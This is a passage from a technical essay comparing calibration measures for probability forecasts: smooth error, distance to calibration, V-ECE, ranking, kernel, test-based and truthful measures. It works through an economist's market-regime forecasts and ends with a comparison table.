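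One defensible view of the jump is that a measure of the forecaster's honesty should barely change when the forecaster has barely changed. Another is that the jump is justified, because the new forecasts contain information the old ones did not. An investor who studied the record could discover that a forecast of 0.451 corresponds to a 60% chance, and ECE correctly measures how misleading the stated number is. Which view is better depends on whether anyone will treat 0.449 and 0.451 differently.

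### Smooth calibration error

Smooth calibration error takes the first view. To see how it works, write population ECE as a search for the most damaging set of weights:

population ECE = max over w of E[w(f) × (Y − f)],

where w can be any function with values between −1 and 1. The best choice is +1 wherever the forecasts are too low and −1 wherever they are too high. In the example this means a jump from −1 to +1 between 0.449 and 0.451. Smooth calibration error uses the same formula but does not allow w to change faster than the forecast. Between 0.449 and 0.451 the weight can change by only 0.002, and the error is 0.00015 instead of 0.149.

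Gopalan and Hu prove that a small change in the forecasts cannot cause a large change in this measure. If the forecasts move by δ on average, so does the term Y − f, and because the weights are at most 1 in size, this changes the measure by at most δ. The weights also move by at most δ on average, because they change no faster than the forecasts. The residuals they multiply are at most 1 in size, so this adds at most another δ, and the measure moves by at most 2δ in total.

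For the economist, the ideal weights would be +1, −1 and +1, which would give 0.035. The limit allows a difference of only 0.1 between neighboring forecasts, so the best weights are 1, 0.9 and 1:

1 × 0.010 − 0.9 × 0.010 + 1 × 0.015 = 0.016.

This is barely above the overall bias of 0.015, which is typical for forecasts of negative returns. If all the forecasts lie between 0.39 and 0.47, the weights can vary by at most 0.08, so the measure reflects little besides the bias. For the swapped 0.42 and 0.48, it gives 0.0018, although the true average error is 0.06.

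If an analyst allowed weights ten times as steep, the economist's error would be 0.025, and with weights 20 times as steep it would be 0.035 again. The slope limit therefore affects the result much as a bin width does. The usual limit of 1 suits a forecaster who uses the whole probability scale, so it isn't a neutral choice, even though it follows from that scale.

### Distance to calibration

Another measure that changes only slightly when the forecasts do is the distance to calibration, which Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran defined in 2023 as the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. For the forecaster who says 0.449 and 0.451, the distance is at most 0.001, since changing both forecasts to 0.45 would make them calibrated.

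The nearest calibrated forecaster can depend on information missing from the record of forecasts and outcomes. For example, it might treat two months with a forecast of 0.35 differently because one was calm and the other turbulent. The definition is therefore paired with two other distances that depend only on the record. The lower distance is the value under the most favorable hidden information consistent with the record, and the upper distance is the value under the least favorable. The true distance lies between them.

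If we again treat the economist's record as the population, the upper distance is 0.035. Without hidden information, equal forecasts must change by equal amounts, and the smallest change that calibrates them moves 0.25 to 0.30, 0.35 to 0.33 and 0.45 to 0.50. The lower distance is at least 0.015, because the calibrated forecasts must average 0.375 and the original ones average 0.36.

Błasiok and colleagues also proved that the lower distance is always between half and twice the smooth calibration error, so the economist's lower distance is at most 0.032. Smooth error is easy to estimate, and theorists are interested in it mainly because of this result. The upper distance is at most four times the square root of the lower one, but this limit is weak at realistic sizes, since a lower distance of 0.016 allows an upper distance of 0.5.

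Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, simplified this theory and added to it. They showed that the lower distance exactly equals an "earth mover's" distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to make the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes perfectly calibrated. They also showed that the upper distance is hard to estimate, because getting substantially closer than the square-root limit can require a number of cases that grows at least with the square root of the number of distinct forecasts. This is an obstacle for a model that never repeats a probability, but not for an economist who uses only three.

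Their paper also shows that forecasts with a small smooth error can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a forecaster says slightly more than 0.50 whenever the event will not happen and slightly less whenever it will. The smooth error is tiny, but a user who acts when the forecast is at least 0.50 is wrong every time. The paper's remedy is to add random noise to the forecasts before acting on them, which limits the loss compared with any other use of equally noisy forecasts. The bound is tightest, up to constants, when the noise is about the square root of the smooth error. For the economist that would be ±0.13, a wider spread than that of the forecasts themselves, which run from 0.25 to 0.45, so the noise would destroy most of the information.

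### How much the jumps matter in practice

Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, defend ordinary ECE against some of this criticism. They worked out exactly where it jumps. If there are finitely many kinds of case, a jump is possible only for a forecaster who gives the same probability to at least two of them. Such forecasters are rare, in the sense that one whose probabilities were drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never be among them. (With infinitely many kinds of case, jumps can occur even without repeated forecasts.)

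Chidambaram and colleagues then built a version of ECE that cannot jump, by adding a little random noise to each forecast on the log-odds scale before comparing forecasts with frequencies. On an artificial example like Gopalan and Hu's, with 1,000 cases, binned ECE alternated between about zero and one half as the number of bins went from 1 to 100, while the smoothed version stayed near zero. On three standard image collections, the two measures gave nearly the same values for every classifier tested, whatever the number of bins. On the two smaller collections, the same model was also best calibrated by both measures. They conclude that the jumps may not matter for real models, but note that their tests are far from comprehensive.

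I find this convincing for image classifiers and less so for regimes. Image classifiers usually give many different probabilities, but an economist who repeats round numbers, or a model that has learned little beyond the base rate, gives the same forecast for many different kinds of month. ECE can jump when such forecasts change slightly. The nearly constant stock model of Dehkordi and colleagues had a related problem, since its ECE rose sharply after a tiny rescaling.

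### Recalibrating on separate data

V-ECE, the method of Berta and colleagues, estimates population ECE itself. It extends their simple two-part split, replacing the bins with a recalibration model:

1. Divide the cases into five parts.
2. Fit a model on four parts that predicts the outcome from the forecast.
3. In the fifth part, note whether the model would raise or lower each forecast. Count the residual as it is for a raise and with its sign reversed for a cut.
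4. Repeat for each part, and average.

As with the simple split, only the direction of the correction matters, so the model can be crude. On average the estimate can't exceed the true ECE.

To try this on the running example, we divide each group at random into five equal parts and use the simplest possible model, which replaces each of the three forecasts with the outcome frequency for that forecast in the other four parts. The result averages about −0.02, so V-ECE would be zero. The gaps are so small compared with the noise that the model often moves a forecast in the wrong direction.

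The method can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence. The economist always favors "not negative", which occurred less often than forecast in the first and third groups and more often in the second. If the observed frequencies are the true ones, overconfidence accounts for 0.025 of the 0.035 and underconfidence for 0.010.

Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 two-class classifiers, drawing artificial outcomes from known probabilities so that they could calculate the true error. The median true error was 0.012. Most methods that fit and evaluate on the same cases overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while the V-ECE variants did so in 13% to 34%. But V-ECE was no more accurate overall than ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins, and methods that reuse the same cases ranked models by error more accurately.

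The advantage was much clearer with three or more classes, where V-ECE estimates joint calibration error directly. It was the most accurate of the five methods tested and typically recovered about 71% of the true error. This makes it the most promising way to check forecasts of a fall, a flat market and a rise together. However, the smallest test sets had 915 cases, and 200 months may be far too few to fit its default model. That model starts from temperature scaling and uses decision trees to correct the remaining miscalibration.

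### Comparing neighbors

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, from September 2026, estimates the squared version of ECE without bins or a recalibration model. Imagine two independent months with the same forecast f and the same true frequency q. The product of their residuals averages (q − f)², the squared error, because their random parts are unrelated and cancel out. Two months rarely have identical forecasts, so the method sorts the cases by forecast and multiplies each residual by the next one:

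rank estimate = (1/n) × Σ (y_i − f_i)(y_{i+1} − f_{i+1}).

On average, the estimate lies between zero and the true squared error. It is only slightly too low unless the error rises and falls many times as the forecast increases. Some such condition is unavoidable, as it is for confidence intervals for the squared error.

When cases are tied, the paper averages the result over all their possible orders. For the economist, this gives −0.0020, almost identical to the debiased squared error. The standard error is about 0.003 if the forecasts are calibrated.

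With distinct forecasts the measure is much noisier. For 250 daily forecasts near 0.48, its standard error under perfect calibration is about 0.016. An estimate would have to exceed 0.026 to be significant at the 5% level, which corresponds to a typical error of 16 percentage points. The debiased squared error with ten equally filled bins has a standard error of 0.0045 on the same data. Comparing only neighbors gives the finest possible resolution but uses very few of the pairs of cases that a wider bin would compare.

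The paper's experiments don't show this drawback clearly, because they average results over 100 samples. They include simulations and four language models that classify Amazon and Yelp reviews as positive or negative, with sample sizes from 100 to 10,000. The average rank estimate was closer to the squared error than binned estimates were, especially when the error changed direction often. An analyst with a single record of returns has only one sample, so can't average estimates this way.

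### Kernel and test-based measures

Kernel measures multiply the residuals of every pair of cases and weight each product by how close the two forecasts are, for example by exp(−|f_i − f_j|/h). Averaging over all pairs and taking the square root gives the economist 0.015 if the width h is 0.4, and 0.019 if it is 0.05. Gopalan and Hu note that each kind of kernel produces a different measure. An analyst who uses one must choose a kernel and its width instead of bins, although the result changes gradually with h.

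Test-based calibration error addresses rare events. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *TCE*, replace the size of each gap with a statistical test. The measure is the percentage of forecasts that differ significantly from the observed frequency in their group. (It still needs groups, which a constrained form of isotonic regression can choose.)

Suppose two forecasters each make daily forecasts for 1,000 days. One always gives a crash a probability of 4%, and crashes happen on 2% of days. The other always gives a negative return a probability of 42%, and returns are negative on 40% of days. Both have an ECE of 0.02, but the first gap is more than three standard errors and the second only 1.3, so at the 5% level the test-based errors are 100% and 0%. This matches the intuition that predicting twice the actual risk of a crash is a serious mistake.

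However, the score depends on the sample size. None of the economist's three gaps is significant, so the score is 0%. With ten times as many months and the same frequencies, the gaps at 0.25 and 0.45 would be significant and the score would be 50%, even though the forecasts would be no worse. The measure is useful for comparing regimes of different rarity in one sample, but not for comparing records of different lengths.

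### Measures that do not reward misreporting

A forecaster can lower ordinary ECE by reporting probabilities they know are wrong. Suppose the economist's 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 were the exact probabilities. Reporting them would give an ECE of 0.045 on average over 200 months, all of it from sampling noise. Reporting 0.36 every month would lower this to 0.027, because one large group has less noise than three smaller ones. A forecaster paid for a low ECE therefore has an incentive to hide the difference between risky and safe months.

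A calibration measure is truthful if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting anything other than the true probabilities. Hartline and colleagues constructed such a measure. They split the forecasts into those below a random threshold between 0 and 1 and the rest, add up the residuals in each group, and divide each total by n. They then square the two results, add them, and average the sum over all thresholds.

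The measure is truthful because it squares the totals. The expected square of a total is its squared bias plus the variance of the outcomes in it. Variances of independent outcomes add up to the same amount however the cases are divided, so moving forecasts from one side to the other can't reduce the total variance. A forecaster can only improve the expected score by reducing the bias, which is zero for the true probabilities. This argument doesn't work for absolute values, because they don't add up in the same way.

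The economist scores 0.0002, while a calibrated forecaster would average 0.0011. For 80% of the thresholds, all three forecasts are on the same side, so the score is mostly the square of the overall bias. Drawing thresholds from a narrower range, chosen in advance, would make the score more sensitive to errors among forecasts that are close together, and the argument about noise would still hold. The ranking measure gives no reason to misreport either, since its average is zero for honest forecasts and never below zero for others.

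### Which measure suits forecasts of returns

The experiments behind these measures used rain in Niamey, images, product reviews, general tabular datasets and simulations, but no financial returns. Nobody has therefore shown which measure works best when forecasts cluster near the base rate and the signal is weak. The theory also mostly assumes independent cases. Dimitriadis and colleagues call for work on dependent cases, which would have to cover stocks that fall together and forecasts whose periods overlap.

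When the regimes are a fall, a flat market and a rise, most of these measures have to be applied to one event at a time. Applying them to "a fall" and then to "a fall or a flat market" preserves the order of the regimes, as the ranked probability score does. V-ECE can assess all three probabilities together but does not use their order.

With a few hundred cases, I would choose the range of the running total and report it alongside the overall bias and the three observed frequencies. The range needs no settings, has moderate noise and can reveal errors inside a crowded bin. The table compares the measures on the running example, and its third column gives the average score of a calibrated forecaster on the same 200 months. The last column covers a constant forecast equal to the sample's base rate. No measure of calibration alone can penalize such a forecast.

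| Measure | Economist's score | Calibrated forecaster | Settings to choose | With crowded forecasts | Ease of reading | Constant forecast perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic (CORP) | 0.00145 | Up to 0.0033 | None | Separates them, but fits noise | Clear curve, score in Brier units | Yes, but shows zero discrimination |
| Running total (range) or cutoff error | 0.015 | About 0.035 | None | Finds errors that keep one direction | Fairly easy | Yes |
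| Smooth error | 0.016 | About 0.03 | Slope limit, usually 1 | Little more than overall bias | Hard | Yes |
| Distance to calibration | Between 0.015 and 0.035 | Above zero | None | Small changes count as small | Easy to state, hard to estimate | Yes |
| Kernel | 0.015 to 0.019 | About 0.03 | Kernel and width | Depends on width | Hard | Yes |
| Test-based | 0% | About 5% or less | Groups and significance level | Depends on groups | Easy, but changes with sample size | Yes |
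| Truthful two-bin | 0.0002 | 0.0011 | Range of thresholds | Mostly overall bias | Hard | Yes |
| V-ECE | About −0.02, reported as 0 | 0 before negative values are cut off | Recalibration model and number of parts | Depends on the model | Easy, same scale as ECE | Yes |
| Ranking | −0.0020 | 0 | None | Separates them, but very noisy if forecasts are distinct | Moderate, squared scale | Yes |
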